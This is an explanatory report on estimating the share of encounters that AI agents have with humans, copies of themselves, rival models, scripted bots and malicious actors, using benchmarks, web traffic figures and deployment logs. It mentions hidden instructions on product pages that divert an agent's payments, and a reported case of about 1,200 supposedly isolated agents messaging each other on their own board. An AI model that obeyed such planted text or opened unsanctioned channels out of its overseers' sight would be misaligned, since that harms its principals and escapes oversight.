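# Estimating the mix of partners AI agents will meet in deployment

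## What a partner mix is and when an evaluation needs one

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that acts for a person or organization, called its *principal*. It might buy goods, negotiate prices, browse websites or post messages, and most of these tasks involve somebody else. An *encounter* is one bounded dealing, such as a negotiation, a purchase or an exchange of messages. A *partner* is any other party whose choices affect how an encounter turns out, including opponents and swindlers as well as collaborators. An agent's *partner mix* is the list of the shares of its encounters that fall to each kind of partner, which add up to 1.

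The mix matters because agents perform better with some partners than with others. Developers usually test an agent with a set of partners before release and average the results. That average predicts performance after release only if the agent meets similar partners in similar proportions. A developer who tests a negotiating agent mainly against copies of itself learns little about the deals customers will get when it negotiates with human sales staff.

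### Five classes of partner

Take an invented purchasing agent that a manufacturer uses to buy parts. It finds suppliers, asks for quotes, haggles over price and delivery dates, and places orders. It may deal with:

- a human, such as a sales representative who reads the agent's emails and decides how to answer them;
- an own copy, where a supplier runs its sales desk on the same model as the purchasing agent (the two programs have different principals and opposed goals, but the same model underneath);
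- a rival model, where the supplier's sales agent runs on a model from another developer;
- a scripted bot, such as a web shop's pricing program that takes 2% off for every hundred units and never goes below a floor;
- a malicious actor, such as a fraudster who poses as a supplier and sends an invoice with his own bank details, or someone who hides instructions in a product page to divert the agent's payments.

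This list excludes the employee at the manufacturer who sets the budget and approves the orders. She speaks for the principal, so her conversations with the agent are not encounters. An agent may well exchange more messages with its principal than with anyone else, so counting those messages as encounters with humans will badly overstate the human share.

Some researchers distinguish principals from partners differently. In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) modelled the user as the other agent. Their motivating case was a virtual assistant that must cooperate with users it has never met. Under the definitions used here, a user whom the assistant serves is its principal, but the same user is a partner when typing to a retailer's customer-service agent, because that agent acts for the retailer.

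### Assigning each encounter to one class

The five classes do not rest on a single distinction. Malice is an intent, a language model is a technology, and being an own copy is a relation between two particular agents. A fraudster may be a person, a script or a copy of the very agent he is trying to cheat. An honest sales representative may paste in whole paragraphs that an assistant wrote for her. Without a rule, two people sorting the same records will arrive at different shares, or will count some encounters twice. Asking these questions in order avoids both problems:

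1. Does the partner seek to defraud, hijack or exploit the agent? If so, it is a malicious actor, whatever technology it uses. Hard bargaining does not count as malice.
2. If not, who or what chose the offers, acceptances and refusals that the agent had to answer? If a person chose them, the partner is a human, even if software wrote the sentences.
3. If a program chose them by fixed rules, the partner is a scripted bot, even if a language model supplied the wording.
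4. If a language model chose them, the partner is an own copy when it runs on the same model as the agent, and a rival model when it runs on another developer's.

Sometimes control shifts partway through an encounter, as when a supplier's chatbot hands a buyer over to a sales representative. The encounter then counts as one with whoever set the final terms. If the supplier's agent negotiated the terms and a manager only approved them, it still counts as an encounter with the agent.

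Strictly, the classes do not cover an older or smaller model from the agent's own developer, which is neither an own copy nor a rival model. An estimator should count such cases separately and state which class it put them in. Putting intent first also makes counting harder, because malicious actors hide and those who go unnoticed inflate the counts for the other four classes.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the rule classifies partners by how their decisions are made and ignores their style. In this benchmark, 13 language models each negotiated a price with a simulated buyer or seller. A set of equations with some random noise determines the counterpart's prices, when it accepts and when it walks away, based on a hidden reservation price, degree of urgency and bargaining stance. A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts each decision into words and has no influence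 on the outcome. Under the rule above, all six of the benchmark's counterpart types are scripted bots, however differently they behave, although anyone judging by their fluent prose would classify them as language models.

### The weighted score

Suppose an evaluator has tested an agent against each class separately and put the results on a common scale, say from 0 to 100. The agent's expected average in deployment is then

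average score = sum over classes of (share of class × score against that class).

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) use the same expression in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, a study of how to train agents for unfamiliar teammates. They call each possible line-up of partners a scenario and weight the agent's expected return in each scenario by that scenario's probability.

The table applies the formula to two versions of the purchasing agent. All its numbers are illustrative.

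| Partner class | Score of agent A | Score of agent B | Share today | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80 | 72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Own copies | 90 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Rival models | 60 | 75 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Scripted bots | 70 | 70 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Malicious actors | 20 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Under today's mix, agent A earns 56.0 points from humans (0.70 × 80), 4.5 from its own copies, 3.0 from rival models, 13.3 from scripted bots and 0.2 from malicious actors, for a total of 77.0. Agent B's total is 71.5. Under the later mix, A falls to 70.0 and B rises slightly to 71.9, so B becomes the better purchase. The ranking changes even though the agents do not, because A is strong with humans and its own copies, B is strong with rival models, and the mix has shifted towards B's strengths. Some of the shares affect this choice far more than others.

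An evaluator who leaves out the weights still assumes a partner mix, because a plain average counts every type of partner equally. Here that means assuming one partner in five is a criminal. The plain average of the five illustrative scores is 64.0 for A and 67.4 for B, so B ranks higher even though A does better in today's market.

The formula also assumes that the test partners within a class resemble the members of that class the agent will meet in deployment. A purchasing agent that scores 80 against business students may score lower against people who have sold industrial parts for twenty years.

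It also assumes that the agent deals with one partner at a time. In groups, scores against single classes of partner can mislead badly. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all the players risk losing whatever they have kept, with a probability that the researchers varied from zero to one. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, nearly always by contributing exactly 2 per round. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which tends to contribute nothing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. If every player contributes exactly 2 per round, the pool only just reaches 120, so one missing contribution makes the group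 fail. Where agents will meet partners in groups like this, the evaluator has to weight whole combinations of partners, as Villin and colleagues do with their scenarios.

### When the shares are not needed

Estimating a partner mix takes work, and some evaluations don't need it. If one agent scores at least as well as another against every class of partner, its weighted average is at least as high under any mix. If B had scored 81 against humans and 91 against its own copies, the manufacturer could have bought B without knowing anything about the market. Checking for this takes almost no effort and can be done before collecting data on shares.

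An evaluator who cares only about the worst partner also doesn't need to know the shares. Villin and colleagues recommend maximizing the lowest score where an agent must never fall below some threshold, and give the example of casualties in surgery. On the illustrative numbers, A's lowest score is 20 and B's is 50, so the evaluator would choose B. But if one kind of partner is so obstructive that no agent can achieve anything with it, every agent gets the same lowest score, and the evaluator can't use that score to choose between them. Villin and colleagues therefore also consider *regret*, the gap between an agent's score in a scenario and the best score any agent could get there, and look for the agent whose largest regret is smallest. Every agent has zero regret in a scenario where none can achieve anything, so that scenario doesn't affect the choice.

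There is a good argument for judging an agent by its worst case, because nobody knows the exact share of each type of partner and the shares change. A low share of fraudsters at release may grow, since those who find an agent easy to cheat have reason to come back. In a related result, Ghosh and colleagues proved that an agent that follows one fixed policy, without adapting to its partner, can do arbitrarily worse than an agent that knows its partner's type. An average could hide such a failure among many good results.

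The argument for using the average is just as practical. A manufacturer that places ten thousand small orders a year cares about the total bill. If it picks B today to protect itself in the 1% of encounters that are malicious, it gives up about five and a half points on the average deal, using the same illustrative numbers.

Experiments give some support to each side. Villin and colleagues trained agents to play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The training partners were nine simple strategies, and the researchers varied how often the agent met each one. A different agent did best on each measure. The agent trained on an even mix had the highest average score, 8.54 points. The agent trained for the worst case averaged only 7.69 but never scored below 3.00, while the even-mix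 agent scored as low as 2.00. A third agent, trained to limit regret, had the smallest worst-case regret. The worst-case agent had trained against a partner that always defects, and had not learned how to respond to one that cooperates.

This apparent drawback of caution disappeared when the researchers brought in 512 new partners, each a variation on the old ones. With them, the worst-case agent also had the better average, 8.34 against 8.07. In a harder cooking game with unfamiliar teammates, it averaged 196 points, while the agent trained with the even mix averaged 151. Both results concern choosing partners for training rather than scoring a finished agent, but they suggest that the average-case approach is only as good as the mix it uses, and an even mix is often a guess.

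### How researchers choose partners now

In most published studies, researchers pick the partners and their proportions by hand rather than estimating a mix. In TERMS-Bench, each of the six counterpart types, including the one its designers call adversarial, fills one sixth of the 1,800 episodes. Equal weights suit the benchmark's purpose, since Zhang and colleagues designed the types to isolate particular weaknesses, but the headline average does not forecast how an agent would do in a real market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a tournament in which five models each play buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. One in five of the 25 pairings is a model facing its own copy, and none includes a human.

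Training works the same way. In the Google study *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a longer prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple rule-based players drawn evenly from all possible ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, argue that test partners must follow the distribution of the partners an agent will meet in deployment. They compared six common kinds of test partner and judged that only human players and hand-written specialist programs, both expensive, could do so. Yet their formal statement of the problem draws partners from a uniform distribution. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, concede that selecting training partners by hand is slow and prone to researcher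 bias.

The easiest partner to pick by hand is a copy of the agent itself, and the evidence of harm is strongest for this choice. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play a cooperative cooking game with agents that had learned in different ways. Agents that had played only with themselves delivered fewer dishes with these human partners than agents that had practised with a program that imitated human play. Agents that had practised with a varied pool of partners, some of them only half trained, did best. Variety of skill was essential. Removing the half-trained and untrained partners from the pool cut deliveries per game from 8.6 to 1.0 with an incompetent teammate, and from 10.6 to 4.7 with the program that imitated human play.

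Villin and colleagues found the same weakness in their own cooking game. With new teammates, the agent trained on copies of itself averaged 117 points, compared with 196 for the worst-case agent. In their worst pairings, the two scored about 7 and 66. In the Google experiment, agents with the mixed training pool learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. The choice of training partners may not fully explain the defection, because the researchers also left out a round of preliminary training for those agents.

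All of these are small networks that learned a single game from scratch. The six-seat game of Huynh and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that production language models adapt better, even though they are trained on a great deal of human writing. The researchers also seated each model beside five scripted partners. Across 1,000 such games, the models made the best possible reply in 186, and in all 186 that reply was the equal share that most of the models pay anyway. So a model can look excellent among its own copies and have no real ability to adjust to other partners. The study covers one game and five models, with ten games per condition, and models may adapt better in other tasks.

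Which model came out ahead also depended on the size of the population. Huynh and colleagues simulated a process in which agents imitate others with higher payoffs. When the risk of loss was moderate or high, the process favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributes least to the pool, in a population of six, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a population of thirty.

Some newer work at least reports results separately for each class of partner. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiate with their own copies, with other models and with business students. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 without extra scaffolding created 80% of the possible joint value in a job negotiation, significantly less than the 87% that pairs of students created. The same model ranked in the leading group when it negotiated with other models over several issues. These results differ partly because the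 own-copy test measured joint value, while the contest between models measured each side's share of it. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) goes further and distinguishes four kinds of partner: those from the agent's own training run, those produced by other methods, imitations of humans, and real people. The weighted formula needs separate scores like these, and it also needs each class's share of encounters, which has to come from records of whom agents actually meet.

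## What web traffic figures say about humans and bots

The largest body of data on humans and bots comes from companies that carry or protect web traffic. In June 2026 Cloudflare, one of these companies, announced that bots now request more web pages than people do, and some news reports took this to mean that AI agents had taken over the web. Using the bot share of requests as the bot share of an agent's partners would give a badly wrong estimate, because it measures page requests rather than encounters. It also describes the visitors to websites, whereas a browsing agent meets whoever is behind the sites.

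### How network companies sort requests

Each time a browser or another program loads a page, an image or some data, it sends the website a request. Cloudflare runs servers that stand between visitors and sites, so it sees these requests. According to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a mid-2026 Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, more than 20% of the web sits behind the company's network.

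Bots that identify themselves are easy to recognize. A request carries a user agent header that names the program sending it, and many operators publish the internet addresses their bots use. A newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, lets a bot sign its requests cryptographically, which makes the name harder to fake. Cloudflare also keeps a list of "verified" bots that it approves by hand, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. To qualify, a bot must serve the broader internet, behave well and comply with standards such as robots.txt, the file in which a site states what bots may fetch.

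For all other requests, the companies have to infer whether the visitor is a human or a bot. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists the usual methods: fixed rules, machine learning, challenges such as CAPTCHAs, and honeypots, which are traps for automated visitors. Detectors may also compare browser fingerprints (combinations of traits such as plugins, screen resolution and time zone) or the way a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. The companies count a request as human if they detect no sign of automation, so agents that drive an ordinary browser are often counted as human.

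Traffic counts can mistake bots for humans and humans for bots. Cloudflare found that an undeclared crawler from Perplexity, an AI search company, posed as Chrome on a Mac and made 3 to 6 million requests a day, in addition to the 20 to 25 million made under the company's own name. Cloudflare may also label a proxy, a relay that many users share, as automated when both people and bots use it.

A declared name can also be false. Slobodan Manic, a website consultant, examined one day of AI crawler traffic on his own site in August 2026 and described it in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare* (2026). About half of the roughly 3,000 requests used the name CCBot, the crawler of the nonprofit archive Common Crawl. But the paths requested most across all the AI crawler traffic were places where careless administrators leave passwords and keys. Manic concluded that a credential scanner was using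 CCBot's name, though he could not check the source addresses. Cloudflare's dashboard counted all the requests as AI crawler traffic.

### The figures and their denominators

Bots made 57.5% of web requests in June 2026 and humans made 42.5%, according to Cloudflare data reported in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026). These figures cover only requests for HTML content, meaning web pages themselves, according to Cloudflare's label for the chart, quoted in *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (Affiverse, 2026). They exclude video, mobile apps and email, as well as the images, scripts and style files that a browser fetches to display a page and that a crawler often skips.

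When all requests are counted, bots are in the minority. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on the same Cloudflare data, puts their share at 35.2% for a week in June. Together, the two June figures imply that humans generate about two and a half times as many total requests per page as bots do. The same gap appears within the United States, where bots made 71.5% of page requests, according to Ukrinform's *Боти вперше перевершили людей за обсягом трафіку в інтернеті*, and 49.4% of all requests, according to TechnologyChecker.

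Bots' share of all requests has kept rising, from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 33.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5% in the third. Some of the latest rise is probably an artefact. Bots averaged 35.2% from 1 to 23 September, then jumped on the 24th and averaged 39.6% for the rest of the month. The jump occurred on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, so TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated. Cloudflare had also relabelled past crawler data, which raised the training share for August from 40% to 48% without any change in crawling. It is therefore worth checking such a series for sudden jumps before fitting a trend to it.

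For web pages alone, the June figure of 57.4% automated is still the one quoted, as in Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026), published in November. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, states only that more than half the traffic reaching its sites is automated, which is true of page requests but not of all requests. Thales, a French security company, reports 53%, but its figure comes from the applications it defends, where bots are concentrated.

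HUMAN Security, which sells fraud and bot protection, uses a different denominator, the AI-driven traffic it observes. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) reports that this traffic grew by 187% between January and December 2025, while traffic from agents that navigate and act on websites grew by 7,851% in a year. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that training crawlers, which collect text for building models, still made up 67.5% of the total. Scrapers, which copy content from sites, grew by 597%. HUMAN puts agents at only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic at the end of 2025.

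Growth of 7,851% means that agent traffic multiplied by about 80. If both growth rates cover the same months, agents started the year at roughly 0.06% of AI-driven traffic. Edwards adds that 2.3% of agents' activity is on checkout pages. Since agents account for 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, about one AI-driven request in 2,500 comes from an agent on a checkout page, and some of those agents will leave without buying.

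TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI developers for access, counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of the year. AI bots thus made about 3% of combined human and AI bot visits. The comparison excludes search crawlers and other conventional bots. TechRadar reported the figures in *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, a title that is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 1 to 31.

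A more recent count comes from DataDome, which also sells bot detection. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers, which operate a browser on a user's behalf, made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August but only about 0.7% of an average month's total. Muse, a personal agent from Meta that became fully available on 22 September, made a third of those September requests, so one product launch can change the agents' share within days.

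It is easy to get the denominator wrong when copying a figure. In their introduction, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria write that 38.7% of the top million websites received AI bot traffic in 2024, but their background section mistakenly gives 38.7% as the share of web traffic that came from AI bots. A site that a single bot visits once a year counts fully towards the share of websites but adds almost nothing to the share of traffic. The researchers also put AI bots at 8.7% of HTML traffic in 2025, so if the background section were right, AI bots would have lost more than three quarters of their share in a year of rapid growth.

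Some sources also misstate the numerator by treating all bot traffic as agent traffic. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed 57.4% of all web traffic to "agentic bots", but the figure covers every kind of bot and only page requests. Weiss and colleagues themselves describe the moment when non-human traffic passed 50% as a threshold for "agent traffic".

### How much of the crossover agents explain

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had expected the crossover in 2027. He attributed it to the rapid growth of agent traffic. Shrivastava cites Fastly, another network company, whose AI-related bot requests rose by about 30% between January and May 2026, roughly 6.5 times faster than human traffic.

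In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah, who works on AI at IBM, argues that older kinds of automation, scrapers and search indexing, have long outnumbered humans online and explain much of what Cloudflare records. She adds that caching probably lowers the human count. Google's AMP feature, for example, serves readers stored copies of web pages, so their requests never reach the original site.

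Caching can strongly distort counts of human and bot traffic. On Fastly's network, fewer than 9% of human requests reach the site's own server, because stored copies satisfy the rest, while more than 51% of bot requests do. At those rates, if bots make 35% of the requests that arrive at the network, they make about 75% of the requests that reach the site's server. A shop owner who reads only her own server's logs could therefore greatly underestimate the human share of her traffic.

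In the sharpest criticism, a blog post titled *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, flyingpenguin objects that Prince ignored the all-requests figure on his own dashboard, and that agents are the smallest of Cloudflare's bot categories while search crawlers are the largest. Cloudflare labels the chart correctly, so the evidence doesn't support the accusation of lying, but the company's data support much of the criticism. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, Weiss and colleagues attribute 52% of requests in June 2026 to AI training. TechnologyChecker reports that requests resulting from a user's action made up 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni, also of Cloudflare, concede that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since their last visit.

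The timing also fits poorly with a sudden takeover by agents. Non-AI bots already made more page requests than humans at the start of 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*, which cites Cloudflare's review of that year. By the same count, AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests in 2025. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria give 8.7%, which probably includes Googlebot, a bot that gathers pages for both search and AI. In HUMAN's data, AI-driven traffic peaked in October 2025 at 3.6 times its January level, and Edwards links the peak to data collection before four model releases in November and December. Swings like this can't be used to estimate how many buyers use agents.

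Agents may well be the fastest-growing part of web traffic, as Cloudflare claims, but the sceptics have better evidence that agents are still a small share of the total. The growth is harder to dismiss, because the count of detected browsing agents more than quadrupled in a month and detectors miss some.

All the companies that publish these counts sell related products. Cloudflare offers bot management and a system that charges crawlers for pages, HUMAN sells a product called AgenticTrust, and DataDome and TollBit are in similar businesses. They benefit from reporting large numbers and from using the word "agent", but this is more a reason to distrust how they describe the traffic than to distrust the counts themselves. The counts come from samples that no independent researcher can match, and even the critics of Cloudflare's announcement take their best evidence from Cloudflare's own data.

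### From requests to tasks and encounters

Readers can learn little about behaviour from a share of requests. Prince gives the example of a person shopping for a camera, who might visit five websites, while an agent with the same task might visit 5,000. He offered this as an illustration in a March 2026 talk, not as a measurement, but *Bots Could Outnumber Humans Online by 2027, Says Cloudflare CEO* (da Costa, 2026) presents it as something agents already do.

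Suppose that people delegate one shopping task in 100 to an agent. The 99 people who shop for themselves make 495 visits in total, and the one agent makes 5,000. Agents then account for about 91% of visits (5,000 of 5,495) but 1% of the shopping.

The general formula is

agent share of visits = d × k / (d × k + 1 − d),

where d is the share of tasks that people delegate and k is the number of visits an agent makes for each visit a person would make. In Prince's example k is 1,000. The table gives the agents' share of visits for other values.

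| Share of tasks delegated | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

An estimator usually has to work backwards, from a share of visits s to the share of tasks:

d = s / (s + k × (1 − s)).

If an agent opens k times as many sites per task as a person does, and agents make half of all visits, then agents perform one task in 11 when k is 10 and one in 1,001 when k is 1,000. A traffic share is therefore of little use until somebody has measured k. A developer can do this by comparing the number of sites its agent opens per task with the number people open for the same tasks. The ratio will differ between a price comparison and a subscription renewal. Crawler visits have to be removed from the traffic count first, since crawlers perform no tasks for shoppers.

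Even a correct count of tasks can overstate the number of encounters, because many tasks never involve the site's agent. Suppose a supplier of the invented manufacturer has a website with a sales agent that quotes prices, and the site receives 10,000 page requests in one day (all numbers here are illustrative). Humans make 4,250 of the requests, crawlers and scanners 5,050, and buyers' agents 700. The human requests come from 500 visits, 45 of which include asking the sales agent for a quote. The buyers' agents open 70 pages per task, which makes ten tasks, and five of those include asking for a quote. The sales agent therefore has 50 encounters, 90% of them with humans, even though 57.5% of the site's page requests are automated.

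### Who visits a site and whom an agent meets

Traffic data are a reasonable starting point for an agent that answers a site's visitors, such as this sales agent or a retailer's customer-service agent, because its partners are among those visitors. But the data should come from the agent's own site, because the share of bots varies widely around the worldwide average. In TechnologyChecker's June data, bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore and 11.8% of those from Mexico. This difference mostly reflects where companies keep their servers, so it does not mean that a sales agent will meet more automated buyers from Singapore. The type of site also matters, as about a quarter of all requests from verified crawlers go to shopping sites.

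Web traffic figures describe a site's visitors, not the partners a browsing agent will meet there. When a purchasing agent opens a supplier's website, its partner is whoever or whatever sets the terms, such as a pricing program, a sales agent or a human representative who answers the enquiry. The site's other visitors are not its partners, and their number does not show how many suppliers have automated their sales. The purchasing agent is itself one of the bots in the supplier's statistics. If every manufacturer switched to purchasing agents tomorrow, suppliers would see their share of automated visitors rise sharply, but the agents would be negotiating with the same sales representatives as before.

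Agents that post on forums are an intermediate case, since other visitors can answer them. But only visitors who write something count as partners, and page requests mostly record reading. Thubron (2026) writes in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* that Cloudflare's figures do not measure attention, time spent or people, and that humans still do most of the posting and shopping.

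Traffic data affect estimates of a browsing agent's partner mix in one indirect way, because sites that receive many bots start to turn them away. According to TechnologyChecker, the share of crawler requests that ended in a type of error that includes refusals rose from 14.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37.3% a year later. The rate for browsing agents may be quite different. Still, the purchasing agent won't encounter suppliers who block agents, however common they are in the market, so any estimate based on a list of suppliers has to account for blocking.

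## Counting partners in deployment logs

An agent's own log records its dealings with others, so it gives the operator a more direct source than web traffic. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for researchers, says a log can include the model's inputs and outputs, tool results, and metadata such as timestamps. The purchasing agent's log would hold every email it sent to a supplier and every reply, but it would probably lack a field for who or what wrote the reply. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding-agent logs, provides prompts, answers, reasoning, tool calls and their results, token counts and file paths, but its listed fields don't include the identity of another party. The estimator has to work out the other party's identity from a sample.

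### From a list of channels to a share

The estimator first lists every channel through which the agent can contact others or be contacted. The purchasing agent might use email, suppliers' web shops, and chat windows on suppliers' sites. Developers tend to list the channels they built on purpose, so the estimator should also go through the tool calls in the log and note every kind that sends data out or brings it in. Even this can miss a channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own. Nobody had planned this contact, and no channel list would have included it.

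The next step is to set a rule for when an encounter starts and ends. Published log studies share no common unit. *AgentLogs* (2026) uses "task" for what other researchers call a conversation or a session. It also cites a Microsoft study of 13.5 million conversations with 95.1 million turns, or about seven turns each. The choice of unit changes the shares when some kinds of partner exchange more messages per encounter than others. Suppose the purchasing agent has 900 encounters of 6 messages each with humans and 100 encounters of 40 messages each with its own copies (illustrative numbers). Its copies then account for 10% of encounters and 43% of messages.

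For the purchasing agent, an encounter could begin with the first message to or from one supplier about one order, and end with a purchase, a refusal or 30 days of silence. A request for quotes sent to five suppliers counts as five encounters. The estimator should set this rule before anyone labels a record, and afterwards check whether a 15-day or 60-day limit would change the result.

The estimator then draws a random sample of encounters within each channel, so that small channels are represented. If the software can only sample messages, long encounters are more likely to be sampled, so each sampled encounter needs a weight of 1 divided by its number of messages.

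A language model can label thousands of sampled encounters, but people should label a subsample by hand, preferably two people working independently. Their labels show how often the model errs, which the estimator needs to correct the count. The log's own labels can mislead the people labeling. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of coding agents, counted a "user" message as human only after ruling out tool results, system reminders and text inserted by an automatic hook. A supplier's mailbox likewise sends automatic delivery receipts and out-of-office notices.

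Finally, the estimator weights the channels back to their true size:

share of a class = sum over channels of (channel's share of all encounters × class's share of that channel's sample).

The table shows an illustrative quarter with 10,000 encounters, of which people labelled 200 in each channel.

| Channel | All encounters | Human | Language model | Scripted bot | Malicious actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
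| Email | 7,000 | 180 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Web shops | 2,000 | 10 | 18 | 170 | 2 |
| Chat windows | 1,000 | 120 | 52 | 26 | 2 |
| Share without weights | | 52% | 14% | 33% | 1% |
| Share with weights | | 70% | 10% | 19% | 1% |

The weighted human share is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.70. Without weights it would be 0.52, because web shops make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of the encounters. The agent's own copies and rival models share a column because a person reading the messages can rarely tell which model wrote them.

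An interval shows how far chance in the sampling could have moved the estimate. The estimate's variance is the sum over channels of W² × p × (1 − p) / n, where W is the channel's share of all encounters, p is the class's share of the channel's sample, and n is the number of labelled encounters in that sample. For the human share, this gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 67% to 73%. Email contributes 91% of the variance, so further labelling should focus on email. The formula is unreliable for a class with only six labelled cases, and a class that never appears in the sample needs a different method.

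This interval is also too narrow if encounters with the same supplier resemble each other. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, that coding agents submitted to public projects on GitHub. About 40% of the variation in how long they took to resolve was between projects. If the correlation within a group is ρ and the sample has m encounters per group, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With ρ at 0.4 and ten encounters per supplier, that factor is 4.6, and the interval widens to about 63% to 77%. Russo measured waiting times, and the class of partner probably clusters more strongly, since a supplier that runs a sales agent will use it with most customers. Resampling whole suppliers instead of single encounters when computing the interval is a simple way to account for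 this clustering.

### Labelling without reading the records

Many companies can't let staff read their customers' logs. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this situation, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works. A language model condenses each conversation into a short description, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details. The software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with few conversations or users. Another model grades each group's summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. Analysts see the summaries and totals.

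The method works at large scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI use may disempower people, used automated classifiers to screen 1,499,397 interactions from eight days in December 2025. The classifiers passed 110,233 of them on for analysis, and no human reviewed the raw text.

To count partners, the classifier should use a fixed set of labels for who or what chose the offers and refusals in each encounter, including "cannot tell". The weighted formula needs only the totals for each channel and class. Grouping free-text descriptions is less suitable, because the privacy rule that removes small groups would also remove rare kinds of partner.

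Totals and summaries can still leak private information, and *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio's protections have no formal guarantee. It proposes an alternative based on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's records have much influence on the output. The noise has little effect on the count for a class with thousands of encounters, but it can be larger than the count itself for a class with five.

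### What the large studies measured

Two of the best-known studies of deployed agents contain percentages that look like partner shares. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and from its public API, on which other companies build agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could not reliably link API requests into sessions, so for the API it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context.

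Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A coding agent that edits the same files repeatedly makes many calls, so a sample of calls overrepresents such work, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is therefore too strong, especially as about half the calls fell outside software engineering.

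The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no human" labels were nearly always right, but some calls labelled as involving a human didn't involve one. Many transcripts contain text by a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a message that the agent is moderating. Partner counts could include the same error, for example when a supplier's sales agent quotes an earlier email from a human colleague.

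None of these percentages measures partners. The human in the loop is normally the principal or someone acting for the principal. If an employee at the manufacturer approved every order while all the suppliers used sales agents, human involvement would be 100% and the human share of partners would be zero. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions doesn't measure contact with outsiders either. Anthropic's example of such an action is an email to a customer, but an agent can also contact outsiders without doing anything irreversible, such as when it asks a web shop for prices. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people again examined how users work with the agent.

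For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues questioned developers instead of reading logs. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or pilot use. Among the 67 that specified the main users, 92.5% named humans (52% employees of the organization and 40% external customers) and 7.5% named other software.

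That 7.5% is five of 67 systems. The 67 were not a random sample, since the researchers recruited through conferences, an online course and their own networks. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 16%. Each system also counts once, whether it serves hundreds of people or a million. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed prevalence estimates.

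Most of these users are principals too. The external customers may be principals or partners, depending on whether the agent acts for them or for the company, and the survey doesn't separate the two. It also leaves out everyone the agents deal with on their users' behalf, such as a purchasing agent's suppliers.

### Code review, where logs name the other side

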